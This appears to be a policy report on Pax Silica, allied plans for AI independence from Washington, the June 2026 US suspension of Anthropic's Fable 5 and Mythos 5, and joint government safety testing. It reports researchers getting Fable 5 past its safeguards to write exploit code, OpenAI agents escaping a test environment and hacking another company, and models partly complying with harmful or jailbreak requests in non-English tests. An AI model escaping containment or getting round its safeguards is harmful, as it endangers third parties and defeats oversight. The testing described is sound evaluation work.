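Washington has announced little funding by the industry's standards. On 26 March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. The $250 million is less than 4% of what the hardware in Colossus cost. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent.

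The most specific project is the Silicon Highway, a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. It would combine shipping records, customs declarations and cryptographic proof of what a container holds, and use AI to estimate the risk of each shipment. Trusted cargo would pass through customs faster. The State Department invited bids for up to $50 million in funding on 12 August and closed applications eight days later. The public listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times notes that this doesn't prove the money was missing, but as of 17 November it could not verify that anyone had won the award.

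Smugglers move AI chips through third countries. If the Silicon Highway works, its shared record of shipments would make that harder, which the Declaration cannot do. It would also put a lot of commercial data into one system, and a company that the software wrongly marked as risky would need a way to appeal. The plans for Panama don't yet settle who would see the data or correct the errors.

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that the text uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because Trump has ordered the American government to call AI by that name. A footnote adds that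 for some participants the term means artificial intelligence.

The ten agreed on two definitions. Sensitive technologies are those whose theft or transfer to "hostile actors" would give a military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage", or whose misuse could endanger the members' security. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, power supplies and data networks that the AI supply chain depends on. The ten did not list the technologies or name the hostile actors, and export officials would need both to apply a common rule. Advanced chips qualify, and "economic leverage" could also cover refined gallium, a metal used in some chips.

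They also proposed five working groups, on regulation that favours innovation, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. They set no deadlines.

### The draft letter and Kazakhstan's two memberships

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and said that a country could not combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that it was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

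Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, reads the letter as an attempt to close the gap left by a non-binding framework. The letter is an odd way to do this, because it would add an exclusivity clause after governments had already signed a Declaration without one, and by Bean's count of members, at least nine of the 35 addressees had never signed the Declaration.

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both sides. Three weeks after signing the Pax Silica Declaration, it joined 28 other states in founding China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 16 July. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026) reports that Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements that month, with a stated value above $15 billion. The agreements covered projects with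 Huawei and a data centre complex at Ekibastuz, planned to reach up to one gigawatt. The stated total is 60 times the entire Pax Silica Fund, which all the members would have to share, though such figures often shrink once construction starts.

The official argues that a country can't credibly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining a body that China designed to promote another. The strongest practical worry is that a government hosting both systems could let American technology leak from one to the other. If Kazakhstan installed restricted American chips in a complex that Huawei engineers maintained, Washington would have good grounds to object. It could address this by attaching conditions to the chips, such as limits on who may enter the building, without forbidding Kazakhstan from joining a Chinese-led organisation.

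Kazakh officials did not answer the letter in public. On 18 August, four days after the leak, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to jointly build an AI research platform. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) treats this as a sign that Kazakhstan was unwilling to choose sides. The agreement is weak evidence of that, because officials had probably planned it before they heard about the letter. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev later told China's Xinhua news agency that AI should not become an instrument of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure". The Times of Central Asia cautions that nothing directly connects his remark to the draft.

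Uzbekistan gave a clearer answer, although it had joined only the Chinese organisation. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said on 24 August that American companies had the most advanced chips and models while China offered much cheaper open-source ones, and that "we would like to have access to both". A poorer country that isn't forced to choose could sensibly run a free Chinese model for tax advice and pay for an American one where it needs better performance.

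The Times of Central Asia reported that, as of 10 September, there was no public evidence that Kazakhstan had received the demand, and that it had not announced that it was reconsidering its place in Pax Silica. It is not publicly known whether the State Department later sent, rewrote or dropped the letter. The San Francisco Declaration, which came three months after the leak, has no exclusivity clause. Kazakhstan did not sign it, but neither did the EU or more than half of the other members, so little can be inferred from Kazakhstan's absence.

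The leak gave Beijing an easy argument. China's embassy said it opposed politicising trade and technology. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the November signatories an "exclusive small circle". The phrase poorly described a group with two dozen members and no loyalty test, but it would fit better if Washington sent the letter.

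### What happens to a member that breaks its word

No member can take another to court over the Declaration, and the text provides no penalties. Besides refusing chips, the United States can leave a country out of new projects or withdraw the favourable treatment that some members expect for their investments. Saeed Al Hajeri, the Emirati minister who signed the Declaration, said that membership would speed up his country's cases before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Losing that treatment would matter much more to a state with billions to invest than to one that mainly has ore to sell.

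Expulsion can also hurt the coalition. Washington wants Kazakhstan's minerals because China has used its own near-monopolies as a weapon in the trade war. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan for disloyalty, China could end up buying the ore. The threat of expulsion works best against members that need American chips and have nothing scarce to offer in return, but their loyalty matters least to the supply chain.

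Partners have very little leverage over the United States. The US government ordered Anthropic to block their citizens from using its two most capable models in the same month that it joined them in promising wider access to compute and trusted models. The signatories had no procedure for objecting. South Korea could in theory withhold memory chips and the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, while Greece has nothing comparable. But if South Korea or the Netherlands did so, it would hurt its own companies and strain an alliance it relies on for defence.

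### No duty to test models

None of the three texts requires anyone to test an AI model for safety. The Pax Silica Declaration calls "trustworthy systems" essential to security but doesn't explain how a government would recognise one. The word "test" appears once in the AI Opportunity Statement, in a passage about freeing companies to "test, deploy, and scale" their systems. The San Francisco Declaration mentions the misuse of sensitive technologies, though its definitions deal mostly with theft, foreign control and disruption. Its working group on security and resilience could take up model testing, but it doesn't have to.

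In February 2026, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 announced an assurance framework for Pax Silica's "compliance demands", according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The Pax Silica Declaration makes no such demands, so G42 was presumably preparing for the conditions on American chip exports. Those conditions mainly concern who can obtain the chips. A company could meet all of them and still train and release a model that helps users make a nerve agent, without any Pax Silica member having examined it.

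Leaving out safety testing can be defended, since Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore already test models through their safety institutes, and a supply-chain group that also tried to agree on tests might never have got started. But this group includes the states that control most of the advanced chip supply, which is the strongest lever any coalition has over AI developers. Belfield would refuse chips to states without certified safety rules. Pax Silica's members have attached no such condition, and those who signed the June statement have promised to favour lighter regulation.

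### Speed in exchange for commitment

The best argument for Pax Silica is that it exists and has grown quickly, from launch to two dozen members in a little over six months. Helberg said that it met a need for something nimbler than the G7 or G20. No parliament had to ratify a treaty, and ten members could agree on the San Francisco Declaration without waiting for the rest, whereas Hungary alone could have held up a NATO decision. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, argues that no country controls the whole AI supply chain and that trusted partners together are more capable than any centrally planned economy. That is true of chips, as the division of work between Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands shows, but less true of minerals, where the coalition needs Kazakhstan because China is ahead.

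The coalition grew quickly partly because signing in June committed governments to almost nothing, which is also why Kazakhstan could join the Chinese organisation in July. Bean reports the criticism that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but considers it the best placed of the multi-country groupings. The November declaration is a modest step towards firmer commitments. If the working groups turned its definitions into a list of specific technologies, and members changed their export licences to match, the coalition would begin to restrict what China can buy. Membership would then require sacrifices, and some of the two dozen members might leave.

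Dependence is harder to fix. The signatories promise to reduce "excessive dependencies" through diverse and trusted suppliers. For minerals, that means buying less from China and more from several other countries. For AI chips and frontier models, the trusted suppliers are nearly all American, so a member that keeps the promise swaps one dependence for another. Most allies would reasonably prefer to depend on Washington rather than Beijing, but they have less reason to be comfortable when the US government can withdraw access overnight and is considering a rule about which other organisations they may join.

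## Why do some US allies plan coalitions without Washington?

Several plans for an allied AI coalition leave the United States out, and a few would use the coalition against it if necessary. They are written for middle powers, states with economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China on their own in AI. Some of the plans predate June 2026, but that summer strengthened the case for all of them because allied governments saw Washington cut off two of the most capable models in a single evening.

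### Eighteen days under export controls

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in important software. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one.

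Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury secretary, and the government acted within about a day. The order, a letter from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities apart, so Americans lost access too. Its older models stayed available.

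The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules on "deemed exports", which treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when the release happens inside the United States. Lawyers disagree about whether those rules cover typing a question into a model. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis pointing out that the software never leaves its American servers. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit against the order.

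The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks ensuring the model had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised the US government early access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting round safeguards), and staff and computing for joint research. Allied governments received no comparable promises. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but nothing suggests that this gave the British government a say in the order or the settlement.

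Whether the flaw justified any of this is disputed. Anthropic says every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that result, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical details that could rebut it.

In *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, Martindale (2026) reported that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that Washington could cut off their projects so abruptly. In *The Moonshot*, an essay written that weekend, Leicht (2026) argues that the order had nothing to do with them, and that the administration was worried about domestic cybersecurity and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. If he is right, allies should find this more worrying than a deliberate threat, because a government that did not consider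 them has made no demand they could meet to regain access.

### Mythos and the summit in Ankara

Mythos 5 is especially important to people who defend power grids and banks, because it will search for flaws that Fable 5's safeguards stop it from looking for. At first only a few allied countries, including Britain, could evaluate the Mythos models, The Next Web reports. In early June Anthropic agreed to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. That month the company expanded Glasswing to around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The order of 12 June then barred all the foreign organisations from Mythos 5.

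On 26 June the US government let a set of American organisations use the model again, but four days later Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign partners with officials. On 1 July Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, was looking forward to "intensifying" the talks on Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, but OpenAI was not a safe alternative either. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that the company had just limited the first release of its next model to users in the United States. Axios adds that the Commerce Department can withdraw access to Anthropic's models again when it sees fit.

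NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. An official told Politico beforehand that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber only briefly, and a former NATO cyber official, Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, explained that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus. The open disputes were about other subjects. Trump said the United States should control Greenland, complained that Europeans had not supported his war on Iran and did not rule out withdrawing more troops from Europe, according to The Straits Times' *NATO leaders meet in Ankara after Trump rekindles disputes over Iran, Greenland*. On the second morning he threatened to cut trade with Spain.

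A few hours later Trump told the other leaders "We want to remain with you", and they jointly reaffirmed an "ironclad commitment" to Article 5, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump tempers fury to end NATO summit on high note* (2026). Lithuania's foreign minister, Kestutis Budrys, advised everyone to "dramatise things less". The alliance held, but hospitals and power companies that depend on an American AI model need access every day, and a president who changes his mind within hours is a poor guarantee of that.

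### Building a frontier model together

Seven months before the shutdown, Abecassis and colleagues described the allies' dilemma in an Oxford-led memo. A state that adopts American or Chinese AI depends on a supplier that could copy its data, degrade the service or cut it off, but a state that holds back falls behind economically and militarily. They reject buying closed models, adopting open-weight ones and backing national champions, because each leaves a state behind the frontier or exposed to foreign pressure. Instead, they propose that middle powers train frontier models jointly, in response to both the United States and China.

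The memo's cost estimates are almost modest. It puts the largest training run at $480 million in 2025 and multiplies that by 2.4 each year, reaching $6.6 billion in 2028. The cost of the leading computing cluster rises from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. The memo warns that these figures are unreliable and cover one run and one cluster, not a year's budget.

Members would begin with public supercomputers such as Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 AI chips, and with five planned EU "gigafactories" of at least 100,000 chips each. The memo projected that the gigafactories would be ready by 2027, but the European Commission opened the tender only in July 2026, and Brookings now expects the first to open around mid-2028.

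Abecassis and colleagues also find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of the 87 presumably live in California, but a project could try to bring them home. Members would concentrate researchers at a few core sites and could earn licensing rights in proportion to their contributions, drawing on the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *Capability club*, published by the European think tank ECFR in February 2026, proposes a similar group led by the EU, with more emphasis on new methods that might reduce the cost.

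Leicht puts the cost of the project at about $500 billion over four years. His coalition would probably start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that they would reliably join, given their ties to Washington and their need for security guarantees. About seven founders would run the project like an American AI company, and each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to handle the politics. He hopes the project would produce a frontier model about two years after it starts.

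| What the money would buy | Leicht's estimate, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and their data centres, drawing 5–6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as cheaper electricity for industry | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Existing AI companies in member states | 25 |
| Rented computing until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
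| Foreign AI agents to write code in the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht's items add up to his headline figure, though some are shaky. He allows about $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but paying them his proposed $5–8 million a year for four years would cost only $3–4.8 billion. His $3 billion for running energy costs looks low, because data centres drawing 5.5 gigawatts use about 48 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $2.9 billion annually at $60 a megawatt-hour. Neither error changes the total much, because chips and data centres make up more than half of it. He budgets $92,000 to $100,000 per chip for these, compared with about $35,000 for the older hardware in Colossus, but his figure also covers buildings, security and a premium for inexperience. He warns that his numbers could be off by a lot but thinks the order of magnitude is right.

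His estimate is much higher than the memo's largely because it covers a whole organisation, including the experiments that precede a successful training run and the AI agents that do much of a modern lab's work. The governments could afford the project. At $125 billion a year, it would cost less than 1% of the EU's annual output, even if Canada and Australia paid nothing. But that is also more than 40 times the public money on offer for the gigafactories, which Brussels has struggled to assemble.

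The memo argues that even a cheaper version would be worth having. It says the investment "is not all-or-nothing", because a project that fell short would still leave behind researchers, data and infrastructure. Leicht disagrees, and thinks that a lab a few months behind the frontier solves nothing, because allies can buy the best models if Washington doesn't restrict them, and second-best models won't protect anyone if it does.

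His argument works for a war in which the side with the better model wins, but it works less well for June 2026, when Anthropic's customers could go back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and carry on. If a future order covered all American models, a European model that was a year out of date would still keep tax offices and hospitals running, and it would cost much less than $500 billion.

### Keeping members in and the chips coming

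Leicht worries that Washington would buy off the members one by one. It could offer Canada, for example, large data centre investments and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. He therefore proposes that members irrevocably commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure access at the start. They would own shares in the lab but lose their contribution if they left early.

Suppose Canada had paid in $40 billion. If it left to accept the American offer, the rule would make it forfeit its stake instead of recovering the money. The offer would therefore have to be worth more to Canada than its shares and its future access to the lab's models. The other members would keep the $40 billion, so the project could survive Canada's departure.

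The rule would be weakest at the start, when a stake in a lab with no model may be worth very little and even a small offer could beat it. It also couldn't lock in everything, since Canada would still control the permits, power supply and police around any data centre on its soil. A strict rule might also put governments off joining, because few cabinets want to pay for a commitment their successors can't leave.

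The project would also need American chips. If Washington blocked their sale, Leicht would have the members withhold chip-making machines, raw materials and, if South Korea had joined, memory. He calls this a "coercion shield". It is meant partly to put pressure on Nvidia, which needs those supplies and has more influence with the administration than Anthropic does. He hopes Washington would not take the project seriously enough to risk its own supply chain to stop it.

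Without South Korea and Japan, the shield would consist mostly of ASML's lithography machines. TSMC already owns the machines that make today's chips, so an embargo would work slowly and hurt Taiwan before Nvidia. Washington could also restrict the project without stopping any sales. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to keep Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The rule puts obligations on data centre operators outside the United States, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It had not taken effect when the law firm wrote, but if Washington can regulate who uses an Nvidia chip in Finland, allies would still depend on the United States after buying the chips.

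### Making market access depend on safety tests

In a Project Syndicate article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on safety. A company would have to submit to independent audits and let testers examine a frontier model before releasing it there. The governments would share testing facilities, set up common incident reporting and agree on red lines around the time of the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

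The condition would apply to both American and Chinese developers, and LaForge and Orr hope it would push both governments towards stronger safeguards. In practice it would mainly affect American developers, who sell most of the leading closed models, while Chinese developers of open-weight models have less to fear from a sales ban.

This is by far the cheapest of the plans, needs no chips and has a precedent. Brookings, which is sceptical of relying on regulation, accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. But a government that carried out the threat would do to its own citizens what Washington did to them in June. If one company refused the tests, buyers in South Korea and Brazil could switch to another. If the White House told every American company to refuse, those buyers would lose the best models while their American competitors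 kept them.

A condition on sales may also come too late, because a model can do harm before anyone buys it. In July 2026, according to the German Marshall Fund, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed testing environment and hacked another company. Audits of how a company handles its unreleased models could help, if auditors had access before release.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that safety advocates should help middle powers pursue their national interests instead of global governance. A minister could fairly reply that testing models serves the national interest, because it is one way to keep criminals out of the country's power grid.

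Countries could also bargain by threatening to change suppliers. According to Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, small groups such as India, France and Japan could together build enough capability to switch to open-weight models or European-designed chips if Washington restricted access. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the threat would put pressure on the United States by moving its allies towards China. Beijing might not cooperate, because it is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to The Business Times' *‘Can’t have it both ways’*.

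Even a successful bargain might not last, because the allies' contribution could lose value as American AI improves. Forethought, a research organisation, considers a deal in which allies keep supplying chip technology and the United States keeps providing frontier AI. Once its AI was powerful enough, Washington might no longer need the allies and could stop honouring the deal. Forethought suggests the possibility of kill switches that would let the allies destroy American data centres in response, but concedes that this is well outside what anyone would currently consider. It is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to such an arrangement.

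### Self-reliance where control matters most

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers build their own capability in selected areas and accept relying on others in the rest. They would share large training runs, computing and test facilities, while each country kept control of its own applications. Brookings sees the best opening in AI for machines and industry, where American platforms are less entrenched than in office software.

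China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and Brookings thinks that competing with it on price would fail. It suggests the group concentrate instead on power grids, hospitals, railways, ports and telecommunications, where a buyer may refuse a Chinese controller however low its price. The plan would keep Chinese suppliers out of sensitive systems and reduce Washington's hold over its allies, without trying to defeat China or the United States. Members could still buy American chips and use Chinese open-weight models where that was safe.

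Partial self-reliance is also expensive. Brookings estimates that it would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, the same order of magnitude as Leicht's project, and acknowledges that existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. It proposes covering much of the gap through public purchasing. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, including public works. If they committed 1% of that to the group's products, suppliers would have €20 billion of orders a year, twice the public money for the gigafactories, and could borrow against the contracts. Taxpayers would still lose out whenever the chosen system was more expensive or worse than a foreign one. Trade rules also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so governments would have to rely on security exceptions.

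The rules on leaving are milder than Leicht's. A country that left or stopped contributing would lose future access to shared models, subsidised computing and other members' public contracts. Members could work with American or Chinese firms but could not divert shared assets to them. A supermajority would approve the main allocations, so no single government could block them.

Brookings compares two European precedents. Airbus had customers who placed binding orders and a company responsible for delivering the aircraft. Gaia-X, a project to create a European data and cloud system, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party had to deliver. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Brookings would start with Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that develops models for robots and industry. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500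 Nvidia chips, so its computing would still depend on American export policy.

Brookings expects the United States to react even to this careful version. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use security ties to discourage members. Brookings points out that the phrase "duplicative initiatives" in the draft letter about Pax Silica could cover a group of allies. The State Department was narrower in October, when it told AP for *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs, Countries Are Increasingly Torn* (2026) that countries could not be trusted partners while substantively engaging in initiatives with "a competing vision for super intelligence". That description might cover a rival frontier lab, but it would hardly cover an allied purchasing scheme for hospital software.

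### Rasmussen's economic Article 5

On 12 May 2026, a month before the shutdown, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general and Danish prime minister, called for an alliance of democracies called the D7, made up of the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. DPA's *Ex-NATO chief urges new democratic alliance amid Trump-era uncertainty* (2026) describes its central promise, an "economic Article 5" under which members would treat an economic attack on one as an attack on all. The pledge would be aimed at coercion by China and potentially by the United States. Rasmussen said that he had admired America since childhood but that Trump appeared to have retired as leader of the free world.

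The D7's members would also cooperate on technology standards and depend less on imported raw materials, but the D7 is not an AI plan. It would still help members respond to US retaliation, which all three designs risk. If Washington threatened Australia's chip supply because Australia had joined a common lab, Japan and South Korea, which make memory and materials that American companies need, would have to respond too. A joint response would make it harder for Washington to pressure members one at a time.

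The promise covers bribes less well than threats, because Washington could offer Australia a favourable deal without attacking anyone. The June shutdown would also have been hard to classify as an attack, since it hit American users along with everyone else and Washington demanded nothing from the allies. A D7 that treated it as one would have retaliated over a domestic security scare that ended in 18 days. Japan and South Korea also rely on American troops, which would give them strong reasons to interpret the promise narrowly.

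### One more competitor

A successful joint lab would add another developer to the race. If a close race tempts developers to skip safety work, the people running a government project that has spent $500 billion and is still behind would be strongly tempted. Leicht's design adds to the risk. The lab would recruit former employees of American companies partly for the techniques they bring, which he calls "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". His czars would look after the governments' safety concerns, but would also tell governments when they were getting too close to slowing the project down.

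Abecassis and colleagues expect the opposite effect. The partnership they propose would not have to satisfy shareholders and could specialise in reliable systems. They think it would also attract researchers who distrust the existing companies, and that those companies might then improve their own practices to keep their staff. This is plausible while the aim is a trustworthy model for government use, but less so if ministers start pressing the partnership to catch up with the United States.

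How much a joint lab would add to the race depends on how close it gets to the leading American companies. Those companies already race each other, so a lab a year behind them would add little pressure. One that drew level would add a lot, but it would also give its members real influence over any agreement to slow down. The lab would reduce the lead over China, because chip production is limited and some of the 3 million chips would probably have gone to American labs. Washington would object that its allies were weakening their own side.

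### The case for managing dependence

Leicht does not recommend his Moonshot for now. He says readers can take it as a plan or as proof of the absurd cost of real independence, and he expects no cabinet to approve it. He would rather allies negotiated access, attracted American investment, adopted AI quickly and became useful enough that both sides would lose if cooperation ended. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* likewise advises countries such as Britain and Canada to concentrate on using AI, for example in farming, shipbuilding and health care.

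Most of the economic benefit of AI comes from using it, so a country that spends $30 billion on better hospitals and factories gains something even if frontier AI keeps advancing. This approach also avoids provoking the United States while many allies still need its protection. Some companies already combine approaches. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments will join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they can, and "build around what we can't".

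Politicians seem to be keeping both options open too. In October 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI. Before that, 20 countries and the EU had jointly called for controls on frontier models. Britain did not sign the joint call, though its prime minister promised to lead work on a global agreement, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

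Leicht himself says that no economic incentive truly binds the current administration, which is a weakness of managed dependence. An access deal with an American company does not bind the Commerce Department, as ENISA found out within days of getting one. Allies would need a deal with the US government that sets out when Washington may suspend access, how much notice it must give and who can appeal. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group where governments could settle disputes over export controls before they escalate. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of AI models and has milder remedies than a worldwide ban. Both proposals would make another sudden cut-off less likely, but they depend on Washington agreeing to limit itself.

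## How do allied governments test the same AI model together?

Allied governments compare how they test AI models mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a forum of safety institutes and similar offices. Its members have run three joint testing exercises since November 2024, and two members ran another test together in 2026. The members have learned more about testing than about the models. Competent institutes that gave the same model the same tasks repeatedly got different scores, sometimes because of a bug and sometimes because they made different but equally sensible choices.

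### A network without "safety" in its name

Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States set up the Network in November 2024 under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member, though the Network's published work is about measurement and has little to do with rivalry. Canada is a member but is not part of Pax Silica.

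The members changed the group's name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain took over as coordinator. The official reason, given in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, is that the group's priorities had evolved and the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology. Britain had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, and the United States had dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June. Governments evidently still wanted the testing but preferred to justify it by security, trust and economic growth. The new name may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, though that is a guess. It describes the joint exercises better than the old one, because they had been about methods from the start.

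The United States has largely stopped testing alongside the Network's other members. Its institute helped to lead the first exercise and contributed to the analysis in the second, but it is not among the nine participants in the third. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), still listed the United States as a member in July 2026. Washington also still influences how the others test, because the Network's first guidance document, which members completed that month, builds on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

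| Date | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia; Britain for hacking | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking |
| July 2025 | Singapore; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking | Unnamed | Agents handling fraud and private data in nine languages; hacking |
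| June 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three, unnamed | Agents doing 12 routine office, customer-service and personal tasks |

### The first two exercises

For the first exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose an open-weight model from Meta and easy public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Easy tasks were enough because the members wanted to compare the testers. The American, British and Singaporean teams each gave the model GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 89.9% and the American team's was 96.4%.

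The teams shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the software that extracts the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on that text's length. A model that had solved a problem could be marked wrong because it phrased the answer unexpectedly or reached the length limit. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Britain's was 94.8%, 1.6 points below the American score. That gap is about two standard errors, based on the institutes' reported margins, so it is borderline whether chance explains it.

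The three countries' scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test, differed because they prompted the model differently, not because of mistakes that debugging could fix. The test includes questions that the given passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. The Americans had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, and it scored 82.7 out of 100. Singapore and Britain both used basic instructions, but Singapore added four examples and got 77.5, while Britain gave no examples and got 73.3. An official who saw only the British score would think the model less reliable than an official who saw only the American score.

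The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. Singapore ran nearly 700 prompts per language on two open-weight models, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, among others, a model would sometimes warn the user about a harmful request and then give part of the instructions anyway.

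Another AI model graded the answers first, and its verdicts looked broadly similar across languages. Human reviewers then disagreed with it in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The human verdicts were also imperfect, because some reviewers changed theirs when they reread the same prompt and most languages had only a few reviewers.

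Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on different computing set-ups. Singapore repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run for each language. That was a reasonable way to save work, but it makes small differences between languages hard to interpret.

For the hacking tests, Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security puzzles, and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, ten times each. The members agreed on the prompts beforehand and all used Inspect, a British testing program, so they had much less work reconciling results than after the first exercise.

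### Agents are harder to compare

The third exercise tested agents working with tools such as email or a web browser. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the published results to 17 July 2025, when the Network met in Vancouver. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something criminal, such as a false identity. In others, the user made an innocent request that would cause harm if the agent followed it exactly, such as posting all the tweets in a file when one contained a password. The larger of the two models behaved acceptably in 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14–35%. Those rates are well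 below those for ordinary chat in the second exercise, though the models and tasks also differed.

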